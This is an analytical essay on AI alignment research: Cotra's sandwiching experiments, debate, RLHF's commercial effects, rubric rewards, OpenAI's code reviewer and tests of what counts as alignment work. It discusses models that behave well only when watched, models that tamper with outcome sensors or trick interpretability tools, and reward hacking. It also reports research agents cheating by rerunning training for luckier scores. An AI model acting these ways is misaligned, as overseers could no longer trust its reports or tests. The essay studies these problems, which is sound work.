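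Bowman and colleagues argue that the difference matters little when people succeed, because developers could train the model further on the answers that people and the model reach together. That seems right for a fixed set of labels, but it is less reassuring when the model is trained against its judges, since training can raise the share of wrong answers they accept. The judges who reached 84% accuracy faced debaters that had not been trained against them for thousands of rounds.

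Some researchers have begun to train debaters. Khan and colleagues mention 2023 work by Ansh Radhakrishnan that used reinforcement learning for single-turn debates, without human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) claims in its title that debate can improve the reward. In a complete version of Cotra's experiment, non-experts would use such a method to train a model on a fuzzy task. Experts would be involved only to compare that model with one they had trained.

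### The business owner and the lawyer

Wentworth gave an 80% chance that nobody could solve the sandwich problem in a way that carries over between subjects without major conceptual progress. Cotra replied that people had put little effort into it, and that it might be anything from pretty easy to very hard. Wentworth thought ordinary life already provided plenty of evidence.

Wentworth described a business owner who hires a lawyer to draw up a contract. The owner knows roughly what she wants but little about law, and the lawyer knows the law but not what she wants. He expected them to produce a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law would, even though the lawyer is trying to help. He had seen the same thing happen with product designers who can't code and with people choosing a mortgage.

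For example, the owner may plan to sell the business in two years and never mention it, because she doesn't know that a contract can restrict a sale. The lawyer knows that it can, but may not think to ask whether she plans to sell.

Rohin Shah replied that the owner could do as well as the expert if she spent a year studying the relevant law. That would be impractical, but developers might get a similar result by dividing the year's thinking into small pieces. Iterated amplification, a method Christiano developed, aims to do this by building an answer to a hard question from answers to easier ones. Each easy answer can come from a person or from a model trained to imitate a person.

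Cotra illustrated the idea with someone choosing where to buy a house. With many copies of herself, she could send one to check a neighbourhood's safety, another to check its prices, and so on. Other copies would combine these reports into a verdict on each neighbourhood, and the verdicts would be compared until one was left.

Wentworth answered that this assumes the problem can be divided up. The method suits buying a house because the buyer already knows that safety and price matter. But the owner can't list the parts of her problem, and a thousand copies of her might all forget to mention the sale. Christiano himself said that nobody knew whether the method would work well enough to replace one person thinking for a long time.

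The experiments can't settle whether models can reliably supply the questions that people forget to ask, because someone had already chosen the questions and each came with two or four possible answers. The analogy with a lawyer is also imperfect, because a business owner can't wipe her lawyer's memory and ask the same question in twenty ways, as Bowman's participants could with their assistant. She could also ask a model to list facts about the business that might change the contract, and one of them might be a planned sale. A sandwiching experiment could test whether models do this reliably if it used open-ended tasks and let experts judge the finished contract.

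### Conditions that hold only inside the experiment

In his comments on Cotra's draft, Yudkowsky accepted that such experiments were worth doing but worried about what people would conclude from a success. The method might work only because the model can't yet understand human psychology in detail, or because researchers have applied little optimisation. It might also depend on the model's surroundings staying the same between training and testing, whereas a very capable system could change them. He wanted anyone who reported a success to list every such condition the result might depend on.

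Existing studies have varied some of these conditions. Khan and colleagues increased the optimisation and found that debate improved, although keeping the best of 16 arguments is weak optimisation compared with reinforcement learning. Engels and colleagues varied the gap in ability and found that oversight got worse as the gap grew. The condition about psychology may already be weakening, because AI systems now persuade people more effectively than champion debaters. The debate studies with fixed stories can't test a system that alters its surroundings.

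Cotra later published a more pessimistic essay about how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover, and a reader asked whether she had changed her mind about sandwiching. She replied that she was "still fairly optimistic". The essay had deliberately assumed that developers would use naive methods. She thought that carefully built versions of debate, amplification and similar methods could make a significant difference, and that sandwiching was a way to test them. Yudkowsky's conditions still apply, but her answer is consistent with a modest use of the experiments to find out which methods fail even while those conditions hold.

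### When the two groups want different things

Sandwiching assumes that the groups differ in skill. Steiner objected that on moral questions they may simply have different values. Suppose most of the crowdworkers oppose abortion and most of the experts support a right to it. A successful method would take the crowdworkers' judgements and produce a model with the experts' views. Steiner then imagined applying the same method to the experts and getting a model that favours legalising infanticide. The experts would hardly accept this as an improvement on their own view, but the crowdworkers had as much reason to reject the experts' view.

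Wentworth replied that the values that matter most for avoiding disaster are rarely controversial and are so obvious that people don't think to state them. One example is not wanting a power generator that someone can easily turn into a bomb. He thought that aligning a system with one person chosen at random would probably turn out reasonably well and would prevent nearly all of the existential risk.

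That may be true of the largest risks, but sandwiching is still a flawed measurement. A doctor and a patient can agree on every fact about a drug and still disagree about how much risk is worth taking for faster relief. If the doctor's choice is the standard, the patient's preference counts as an error. Researchers can avoid this by using questions with factual answers, as the debate studies did, but they then learn less about fuzzy tasks such as giving advice, where a good answer depends partly on preferences. A better design would ask experts to judge the facts and reasoning in a reply separately from its recommendation.

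### When no group stands above the model

Sandwiching also needs experts who outperform the model, and in some subjects experts are losing that advantage. Individual doctors, for instance, no longer write better replies to typed medical questions than the best models do. Cotra foresaw the problem and gave the example of a model that picks stocks better than any hedge fund analyst.

Cotra hoped researchers could do most of the work before reaching that point. If the same tools had helped people at several levels of skill in several subjects, she saw no particular reason for them to stop working when models went from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better. Researchers can check part of this by repeating the test at higher levels of expertise, with crowdworkers trying to match nurses, nurses trying to match family doctors, and family doctors trying to match specialists. If the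 share of the gap they close shrinks at each level, the method probably won't work at the next one. But Cotra's argument covers only a small step past the experts, and the results of Engels and colleagues give a reason to worry about large ones.

She also suggested three substitutes for the missing experts. One is to give analysts and ordinary people the best available assistance, then compare the models each group trains. If the assistance works, the models should behave alike because the trainers' own expertise should hardly matter. If the models disagree, at least one must be falling short, but agreement would prove less, since both groups might have accepted the same mistakes from the same assistant.

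Researchers could also use hindsight as a substitute, training one model on analysts' feedback and another on what stocks did over the following year, then measuring how far the first falls short. Hindsight doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it is slow and noisy. To distinguish a model that is right 52% of the time from one that is guessing, researchers would need about 2,500 independent picks, and stocks that rise and fall together aren't independent. In medicine, an infection may clear up within days, but a rare harm to the baby may not be visible for months. Cotra wanted to use outcomes only as a check during research, because she feared that developers who trained on them would eventually face systems able to tamper with the cameras and sensors that record the outcomes.

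The last substitute is to look inside the model and check whether it is using the information it has learned. Her idea of building tools that teach professionals new things about Go can be tested independently through game results. If players who study a tool's explanations start winning more often, the tool has probably revealed something real. A tool that explains why a model recommends one antibiotic over another can't be tested this way, so researchers would first have to try it on questions where doctors still know the answer.

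## Would companies do this work anyway?

Sandwiching is a wasteful way to build a product. A company that wants a good medical assistant will hire doctors to train it, and has no reason to find out whether people without medical training could have trained it. This suggests another argument for the criterion. Where people can label the right answers, a company can buy labels, fine-tune a model on them and sell the result, so it will do that even without alignment researchers. A charity that pays for the same training adds nothing. On this view, fine-tuning is worth calling alignment work only where people can't provide good labels.

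The argument treats three separate questions as one: whether a project is alignment work, whether it would happen without alignment researchers, and whether it speeds up the development of AI. Brakes are safety equipment even though car makers would fit them without a subsidy and a charity could sensibly refuse to pay for them.

Even when labels are available, a company may not buy them. In an online discussion of RLHF, one commenter suggested leaving human feedback to the companies, which need it for their products, so that safety researchers could work on the problems it doesn't solve. Another replied that companies might not attempt something like Redwood's project. Its stories were easy to label, but few customers would pay to cut the failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a billion.

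It also matters when companies would have done the work. Cotra guessed that if Christiano, who was motivated by long-term risk, hadn't led the Reddit experiment, nobody would have published one of similar scale and quality for another year or so. If she was right, companies would have done it eventually, but alignment researchers still gained about a year.

### How Cotra's projects differ from product work

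Cotra expected readers to suspect that she was recommending what companies would already do for profit, and gave three differences. First, a company that wants better results can often get them most cheaply by making the model larger, while her projects improve a model of fixed size. Second, a company looks for easy tasks, such as those where matching human examples is enough to make money, or where a program can check that a robot's arm reached the right place. Her researchers would pick tasks because they are hard to supervise. Third, a company can use any trick that works for its own product, and has little reason to ask whether the same method would work on another subject or a model 100 times larger.

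As a rough test, she also suggested that someone who understands machine learning should be impressed that the researchers got the model to do the task at all. She thought most commercial projects put a lot of hard work into reaching an outcome that nobody much doubted.

The first difference still separates two kinds of work, but the others depend on the market. Once every competitor has used up the easy tasks, companies have to profit from harder ones. A company that sells one model to doctors, lawyers and programmers also has good reason to prefer methods that work for all of them.

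In 2021 Cotra estimated that the whole industry spent at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year on projects built around human demonstrations and feedback, compared with tens of millions on other alignment research. She thought little of that money went toward general methods for getting models to exceed people. She also doubted that an area loses value as soon as others enter it. A newcomer to a nearly empty field has few people to learn from or hire, so for most people the value of joining rises as the field starts to grow and falls only later. People worried about long-term risk could also set the field's standards before companies arrived, which is a reason to fund some work because companies are about to do it.

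### A hundred dollars for every dollar

Research that makes models more useful might attract investors and speed up the development of dangerous systems. Cotra answered this concern by comparing budgets. If AI as a whole receives $50 billion a year and her type of alignment work receives $500 million, an extra $5 million expands the alignment work by 1%. To expand AI as a whole by 1%, the same $5 million would have to attract another $500 million of investment, or $100 for every dollar spent.

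She thought the work was unlikely to bring more investment into AI, since investors were already excited and the laboratories were already working hard to excite them. Some of the researchers would also be replacing people who would have done similar work for profit. But she conceded that an impressive demonstration is much more likely than a written argument to attract money, and she was somewhat less enthusiastic as a result, largely because she deferred to people who took the concern more seriously.

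Expanding both budgets by 1% isn't obviously a fair trade, because safety research may need time more than money. An average ratio can also mislead if nearly all projects attract no investment and one attracts billions, and by early 2023 there may have been such a project.

### The dispute over ChatGPT

Christiano published a defence of his RLHF research soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote that before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in what would go wrong once someone did. Making the method work let people study its failures in real models. It also supplied a component that other alignment proposals need, as the InstructGPT team argued too.

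He didn't think the work had done much to speed up AI. He argued that imitation worked nearly as well for companies' purposes, and that the more valuable RLHF became to them, the more certain they were to develop it themselves. He thought holding it back would have led people to underestimate what models could do, and investment would then have risen more abruptly later. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

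There were earlier signs that companies would want RLHF. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a reaction to the InstructGPT paper, pointed out that InstructGPT's success against a much larger GPT-3 should interest even people who care only about capabilities, because a smaller model is much cheaper to run. But the comparison was with GPT-3 before any fine-tuning, so it does not test Christiano's claim that imitation would have done nearly as well.

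Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He wrote that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI as $10 billion in extra investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with at least half of that effect. By his figures, the research passed Cotra's threshold of 100 to 1 if it cost less than $50 million, which seems likely for a small team over a few years. But the threshold may be higher, because Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, several times what Cotra had assumed.

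Christiano thought the free and convenient chat interface mattered more. In his view, people hadn't noticed how good the models already were, and would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. Once he and Habryka had agreed on what to count as AI investment, $10 billion came to 2–5% of the total, and Christiano no longer found the figure unreasonable. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go disproportionately to labs trying to build very capable systems and saw some chance that the race would get much worse.

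OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning and text-davinci-002 without it, and Christiano saw only modest differences between them. Commenters pointed out that the training data may have differed too. More importantly, text-davinci-002 had learned to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, so both models depended on human feedback. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning added little, but it doesn't show what a company could have sold without human ratings.

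Microsoft's first Bing chatbot became notorious in early 2023 for behaving badly. Habryka relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behavior as further evidence that companies had no adequate substitute for RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly.

Another objection was that Christiano's research either achieved nothing, because companies would have developed RLHF anyway, or accelerated AI, because they wouldn't have. He replied that doing something sooner or differently still has effects, and that one has to weigh the good ones against the bad. That seems right, and it applies equally to the economic argument for the criterion. A year's head start on a method that companies will eventually want can be worth funding, but it can also do harm if the companies make better use of the year than safety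 researchers do.

Nobody in this dispute asked whether ChatGPT knew more than its labelers, because neither its commercial success nor its effect on investment depended on that. Christiano wrote that improving or studying RLHF isn't automatically alignment work and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure, so he wasn't using RLHF's history to justify all such research. His examples included training models to answer correctly where overseers can't easily judge, which fits the criterion that the model outperform its overseers. But they also included preventing failures too rare to appear in the training data, and correcting obvious untruths when there is good reason to think the model "knows" better.

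### Improving RLHF and building on it

*Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (Buck Shlegeris, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of RLHF research. Some projects improve RLHF itself, for instance by getting the same result from fewer ratings. Others use RLHF as part of a larger method, such as having AI systems help people judge outputs, or adversarial training (training a model on failures that people have sought out, as Redwood did).

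He thought the first type probably helped alignment a little but might also speed up AI, and he didn't normally recommend funding it. If people did it, he preferred that they do it privately. He expected much of the best alignment research to be of the second type, because RLHF alone doesn't help with a treacherous turn or with overseers who can't tell which actions are good. He compared RLHF to backpropagation, the algorithm that adjusts a neural network's parameters. Almost any plan for safe AI will use it, but he wouldn't call it an alignment technique.

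One commenter questioned whether the two types are so distinct. A million ratings at a minute each take about 16,700 hours. If a better algorithm needed only 5,000 ratings, an expert could spend more than three hours on each in the same total time. That might improve supervision as much as several rounds of debate in front of hurried laypeople. Shlegeris himself had noted that alignment would be much easier if it took thousands of labels from an excellent team instead of millions. The commenter added that the larger schemes also have commercial value, since adversarial training reduces the offensive outputs that discourage companies from releasing models.

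Shlegeris's distinction is useful for asking which unsolved problem a project's better feedback is supposed to help with. It doesn't identify work that companies would never do or work that can't hasten AI. It also classifies projects differently from the criterion that the model must outperform its overseers, which excludes Redwood's adversarial training.

### Grading without an answer key

The economic argument predicts that companies will train models where answers are easy to check and neglect the rest. The first half of this prediction has held up well, as models have improved fastest at mathematics, coding and games. In a passage quoted by The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher reveals details of new AI model with potential performance leap*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy argues that the more verifiable a task is, the more easily the new methods can automate it.

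Companies have also worked on tasks that are hard to verify. The blog post *How Confident Are You, ChatGPT?* quotes Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's 2025 entry for the International Mathematical Olympiad, saying that his team was excited by progress on these tasks, and that it departed from their earlier focus on verifiable rewards. The task here was to write long proofs in ordinary language, which no simple program can check. Skilled mathematicians still can, so this was progress on fuzzy tasks but not beyond human judgement.

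Several developers have published how they train on such tasks. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using the model's own verdicts as feedback on open-ended questions. DeepSeek had the model vote on its judgements, and six votes raised its score on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better reply, from 87.0 to 89.6. All six votes come from the same model, so they may share its mistakes.

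*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes separate rewards for tasks with and without checkable answers. For tasks without checkable answers, a second model compares each reply with a fixed reference reply and estimates how likely the new reply is to be better. For research reports, a model marks each criterion in a rubric as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The "partially satisfied" verdicts often conflicted with experts' preferences, so the developers reduced the three verdicts to two, and the model being trained then learned faster to do what experts wanted.

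A model can write the rubric too. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), researchers gave a model a question and a reference answer and asked it for essential, important, optional and pitfall criteria. For the pregnant patient, an essential criterion might be that the reply recommends nitrofurantoin, and a pitfall might be recommending ciprofloxacin because it works well in other patients. The medical knowledge comes from whoever wrote the reference answer, and the rubric makes it easy to apply that knowledge to thousands of replies.

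Even with an accurate grader, a rubric can still leave something out. For example, nitrofurantoin is a poor choice for someone whose kidneys work badly, but if no criterion mentions kidneys, a reply that never asks about them loses no marks. Training could then favour short, confident replies that skip the question. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about failures like this.

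According to Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, firms such as Mercor and Surge sell AI laboratories expert-written rubrics for healthcare, law and finance. Wing is an investor and has an interest in making this market sound promising, but its account fits the developers' reports. Contrary to the simple version of the economic argument, companies are paying a good deal to train on fuzzy tasks. In most of these cases, though, they are applying expert judgement to more examples, and an expert with enough time could still have graded each answer.

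### A code reviewer for sale

OpenAI's automated code reviewer comes closer to what Cotra had in mind. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that AI systems now produce more code than people can thoroughly check, and that the code may contain serious flaws "whether accidentally or intentionally". They trained a version of OpenAI's coding model, Codex, to review proposed changes, with the ability to search the whole codebase and run programs. OpenAI's 2024 critic was built for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for everyday use. By October 2025 the new reviewer was checking more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company, as well as every change made inside OpenAI.

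Commercial use affected the design. A reviewer that raises too many false alarms annoys programmers until they switch it off, so OpenAI accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs in return for being right more often. Trębacz and colleagues want comments that maximise

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}},$$

where $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost that a correct warning avoids, and the other two costs are the time needed to check a warning and the harm done by a false one. Suppose checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm costs the equivalent of 20. A warning that is 50% likely to be right, about a bug that would waste 200 minutes, is worth $100 - 10 - 10 = 80$ minutes. At 2%, the same warning is worth about −26, and the reviewer should keep quiet. If the possible flaw would cost 10,000 minutes, however, even the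 2% warning is worth about 170.

Whether the reviewer mentions unlikely disasters therefore depends on how severe its developers rate them. A company that counts only its own losses and its customers' will underrate the severity of flaws that mainly hurt other people. A commercial reviewer and one built for safety could differ considerably in how they treat such flaws, even with the same model and formula.

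OpenAI also keeps the graders it uses in training separate from the reviewer it ships. In training, a grader can have extra information about the task, and it is acceptable for it to be oversensitive. A model trained to score well with the shipped reviewer might start writing code in a style that the reviewer happens to rate highly.

The results are partly encouraging. Programmers changed their code in response to 53% of the reviewer's comments on changes people had written, and 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex. The second figure is the one that matters for oversight. Trębacz and colleagues consider the two similar enough to suggest that the reviewer isn't more lenient with Codex's code. But the reviewer and the writer are the same underlying model, so they may miss the same bugs, and those bugs wouldn't affect either percentage. In another test, which used only bugs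 that people had already confirmed, the reviewer's ability to find bugs fell faster on Codex's code than on people's when it had less computation. The researchers acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to get round its own checks.

This reviewer also speeds up AI development. OpenAI's engineers use it daily, and it has caught problems that would have blocked launches or spoiled valuable experiments. Work on a task that people struggle to supervise can still help a company build more capable models.

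### When companies pay for oversight

In a talk with the same title, Trębacz says that people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it, and calls falling behind the "oh no zone". OpenAI's product shows that companies will now pay to avoid this, at least when reviewers are short of time. It is weaker evidence that they will pay to supervise work no human reviewer could judge, because OpenAI relied on people to assess the product's comments and confirm the bugs.

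Companies' incentive to build new methods of supervision depends on whether anyone notices the model's mistakes. Faulty software tends to crash, lose data or let in an attacker, and the customer complains. But a patient who receives slightly worse advice than the model could have given will probably never find out. A company can also train on the tasks people can judge and rely on the model to behave equally well on the others. Leike describes an extreme version of this as collecting a lot of human feedback and hoping for the best. Relying on the model in this way costs much less than building new methods of supervision, and customers who can't tell the difference won't pay more for them.

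If companies start paying for supervision beyond human judgement, then by the economic argument that work would stop counting as alignment, since it would happen anyway. Yet it would still meet the criterion, because the fine-tuned model would outperform its overseers. The economic argument therefore supports a different rule, that charities should fund what companies leave undone. The work that meets this rule changes from year to year. In 2021, training AI systems to help people find flaws in code would have been a strong candidate. Today, a funder would probably learn more by having outsiders plant subtle bugs in code written by Codex and count how many OpenAI's reviewer misses.

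## Other tests of what counts as alignment work, compared on the same cases

Four other tests of what counts as alignment work are based on whether a project's methods carry over to other tasks, whether it improves safety by more than general progress would, whether it helps with models that behave well only while people are watching, and how the researchers go about their work. A rule that charities should fund what companies leave undone is useful to charities, but it doesn't define alignment work.

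### Methods that carry over to other tasks

Hubinger told Cotra that he would much rather have someone work out how to get truthful answers from GPT-3 than how to get good medical advice from it. Getting good medical advice takes a lot of work specific to medicine. A team might have to collect cases of infection in pregnancy and decide when a reply should send the patient to hospital, and none of that would help anyone align a model that gives legal advice. He also thought that people who study honesty directly can try many techniques quickly, while a team that has to give its users a working tool can't.

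He compared this with research on Go. Working on Go teaches a researcher a lot about AI in general if the methods would suit any task, but very little if they are tricks specific to Go. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning counts as alignment work to the extent that it teaches researchers how to get models in general to do what people want.

Cotra replied that she treated usefulness only as a sign that a team had picked a hard enough problem, and that researchers should skip the rest of the product work. But she couldn't see how to completely separate alignment from tasks, because in her view an aligned model is trying to do what people want, and people always want something specific. Some of her tasks also had little to do with honest answers. For example, she wanted people who can't program to supervise a coding model, and people who write badly to train a model to write a good mystery story.

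Cotra pointed out that OpenAI's team, in its work on Reddit summaries, had made the model much more useful than GPT-3 without things a real product would have included, such as demonstrations by expert writers and hand-written rules. Hubinger agreed that this was the open-ended research he had in mind. Both wanted general techniques, with particular tasks as case studies, though Hubinger still expected Cotra's pitch to attract a lot of "useless product engineering".

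The case for this test is that future systems will do work nobody has specifically trained them for, so a remedy that works only for antibiotics is of little use. Its weakness is that capability research can be just as general. A better training algorithm improves a model at almost everything, whether or not it makes the model safer. Some methods advance both capability and alignment, and *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an online guide to such work, gives RLHF as the most prominent example. Generality is therefore a good reason to prefer one alignment project to another, but it can't distinguish alignment work from capability research.

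### Safety scores and general capability

One test is to count only improvements in safety that more capable models wouldn't have brought anyway. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this in *Safetywashing*, whose title refers to presenting progress in capability as progress in safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and arranged them in a matrix $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, rescaled so that every benchmark had the same mean and spread. They then found the weights $v$ (of unit length) for which the weighted totals $Bv$ vary most from model to model. These totals, which captured about 71% of the variation in the scores, served as the models' capability scores. For each safety benchmark, the researchers compared the models' order on capability with their order on safety, using Spearman's rank correlation.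 If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $i$, and none of the $m$ models tie,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

The result is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues give it as a percentage:

| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | replies that people would prefer | 78.7% |
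| Chatbot Arena | users' votes between two chatbots | 62.1% |
| GPQA | graduate science questions, used in oversight research | 77.7% |
| QuALITY | the story questions from the debate experiments | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. MT-Bench, a standard measure of alignment with human preferences, therefore behaved like another capability benchmark. A company could raise its MT-Bench score by training a larger model and call the result safer. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so a company couldn't rely on scale to reduce it.

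*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary for an online forum by some of the same researchers, advises safety researchers to work on problems that scale won't solve and leave the rest to capability researchers. It adds that if AI begins to automate AI research, little computing power may be left for safety, and using it to make models more intelligent would be a mistake. I think this is the best argument for the test.

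The evidence on scalable oversight is less convincing. Ren and colleagues describe many oversight methods as repackaged ways of improving capability, partly because scores on GPQA and QuALITY correlate so closely with capability. But oversight researchers use these questions because they have known answers. When debate made judges more accurate on the QuALITY questions than a single adviser did, the difference came from the form of supervision, regardless of how well models answer those questions by themselves. Ren and colleagues do have a point that existing evaluations of oversight methods don't separate safety from accuracy.

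A correlation across models also can't show what a training method does to one model. Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 70 on a safety test, in the same order as their capability, so that $\rho = 1$. A new method adds 15 points to each score and doesn't change capability. The correlation is still 1, even though the method improved only safety. Ren and colleagues report a real example, the Brier score, which measures the quality of a model's stated probabilities. Its correlation with accuracy across language models was 95.5%, but they accept that it may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. Researchers who apply the independence test to a fine-tuning project should therefore measure the same model's safety and capability before and after.

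A reader of the forum summary objected that the correlations mostly reflect how companies have trained models in the past, since newer models are more capable and have probably had more safety training too. One author agreed that the figures don't establish an intrinsic or causal connection. The authors also hope for training methods that make safety improve along with capability. If every company adopted such a method, the correlation would rise, and the research behind it would start to look like capability research because it had succeeded.

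Later studies confirm that the figures depend on which models researchers include and how they score them. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and says which are unsafe. Across nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of 0.85 with its general knowledge. Across 20 models, that correlation was only 0.16, but it was 0.71 for a measure that also gave credit for spotting unsafe records.

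Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently, so a low correlation between one of them and capability is weak evidence about safety in general. They also found support for Ren's warning, since accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias test companies report for a new model, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

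A negative correlation also has to be interpreted carefully. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design a weapon. That ability would be a real danger, but it wouldn't mean that GPT-5 was worse at doing what its developers wanted.

### Models that behave well only while observed

A model that can recognise a test may behave well for that reason alone. Let $q$ be how often it misbehaves when it takes a situation to be real, and $d$ the share of tests it recognises. If it always behaves well in tests it recognises, the failure rate that testers observe is

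$$(1-d)\,q.$$

With $q = 10\%$ and $d = 90\%$, they see failures in 1% of tests. Suppose further training reduces this to 0.1%. The model may now misbehave only a tenth as often ($q = 1\%$), or it may misbehave as often as before but recognise 99% of tests ($d = 99\%$). The scores are the same in both cases, though in the second, training has made the danger harder to find.

Another test counts work as alignment only if it bears on the treacherous turn, the problem of models that behave well only while someone is watching. Cotra expected critics to raise this problem against her proposal. She hoped that milder treachery would appear first, and she also compared her proposal with the alternatives. Only part of the conceptual research of the time aimed directly at solving treachery, and nobody knew whether it would succeed. Research on small games and mainstream work on reliability mostly didn't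 try. She admitted that not designing her projects to uncover treachery was a weakness, but thought it a small disadvantage relative to equally practical work. She noted that one could also conclude that all of these approaches were doomed.

Her answer is reasonable as advice about where the next researcher should work. It doesn't settle whether her projects help at all with the danger that most worries her critics, and she was very uncertain about that herself.

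The test has its own drawbacks. It excludes work on failures that a model makes whether or not anyone is watching, such as choosing the wrong antibiotic for the pregnant patient, even though these failures also cause harm. Success is also hard to recognise, because a team that stops finding treachery may have either removed it or hidden it.

Tools that reveal what a model is "thinking" might help with the second problem. Yudkowsky compared them to warning lights, which he expected to go out once a system could hide both its thoughts and its intention to hide them. That should take more ability than deceiving people through behaviour, so the tools would at least work for longer than checks on behaviour. Hubinger believed that developers had already lost if a model was trying to trick the tools, so he wanted to use them earlier, to find training methods that don't produce such a model. Cotra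 preferred not to train models to look good to the tools, in case that made the tools unreliable. Hubinger considered this risk manageable, because he expected a training algorithm to be much easier to guard against than a deceptive model.

### Defining alignment research by its methods

Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, argued that "alignment" and "capabilities" are mainly properties of AI systems, and that using the words to sort research causes problems. Sorting projects by their effects is difficult because nobody can predict these well. Darwin's study of barnacles and finches, for example, led him to principles that govern all living things. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Yudkowsky considers most existing research useless or harmful, while Christiano has defended his work on RLHF.

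Ngo adds that most machine learning research belongs in neither category, because it improves performance in some narrow area and probably won't generalise far. He calls this applications research, and the clinic that trains a model on its doctors' replies is a good example. Under the criterion, the clinic's work counts as capability training because it isn't alignment work, even though it hardly makes AI systems in general more capable.

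Ngo sorts research by two features of the work itself. The first is whether it aims to improve average performance or to prevent the worst misbehaviour, which may be very rare and occur mainly when a model expects nobody to notice. The second is how far it tries to understand the cognition inside a model, rather than describing the model's behaviour or just getting it to work. Ngo classes research that focuses strongly on both preventing the worst misbehaviour and understanding cognition as alignment research, and research at the opposite extreme as capability research, with a spectrum in between.

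Ngo compares most machine-learning researchers to behaviourist psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who explained what animals and people do through rewards and punishments and considered mental states beyond the reach of science. Psychologists eventually found that they couldn't explain language or complex animal behaviour that way. Ngo expects something similar with AI. The more consistently a model behaves across tasks, the harder it becomes to predict its behaviour without looking at what produces it.

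The definition is practical because a funder can apply it to a proposal without forecasting the results. But Ngo chose these two features because he expects research that has them to prevent disasters, so the definition itself depends on a forecast. Someone who thinks overseers' mistakes are the main danger would choose different features. Ngo also admits that placing a field on the spectrum is subjective. He classes work on resisting adversarial attacks as engineering, despite much rigorous science on the subject, because the best remedies are still makeshift.

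In the comments, a reader preferred to call research alignment if its main goal is to make AI aligned. Ouyang and colleagues similarly appealed to purpose when defending InstructGPT. Ngo replied that someone could then read everything Chris Olah has written on the inner workings of neural networks and still not know whether it was alignment research. Under this test, training a more powerful model would also count if the company did it to study the model's safety. The reader answered that people usually state their motives and can judge them more easily than the long-term effects of their work. Ngo feared that grants would then go to applicants who had learned the right phrases. Another commenter considered Olah's work close to irrelevant to alignment, so agreeing on how someone works doesn't settle whether the work helps.

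### Agents that repair known failures

All these definitions date from when people did the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave part of the research to AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to correct ten faults, one at a time, in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included sycophancy, deception, social bias and giving in to jailbreaks.

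Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read about earlier attempts, propose a training method, and run it for about half an hour on a single graphics processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

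The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 80%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 43%. A method that left even one benchmark unimproved would score zero. The rules barred the agents from using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model, and about three quarters of their methods used the small model's own outputs. To that extent, the agents were drawing out behaviour the models could already produce.

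For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers experienced in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on a proposal. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on every one, after 6.4 hours on average. They acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents rerunning the same training to get a luckier score.

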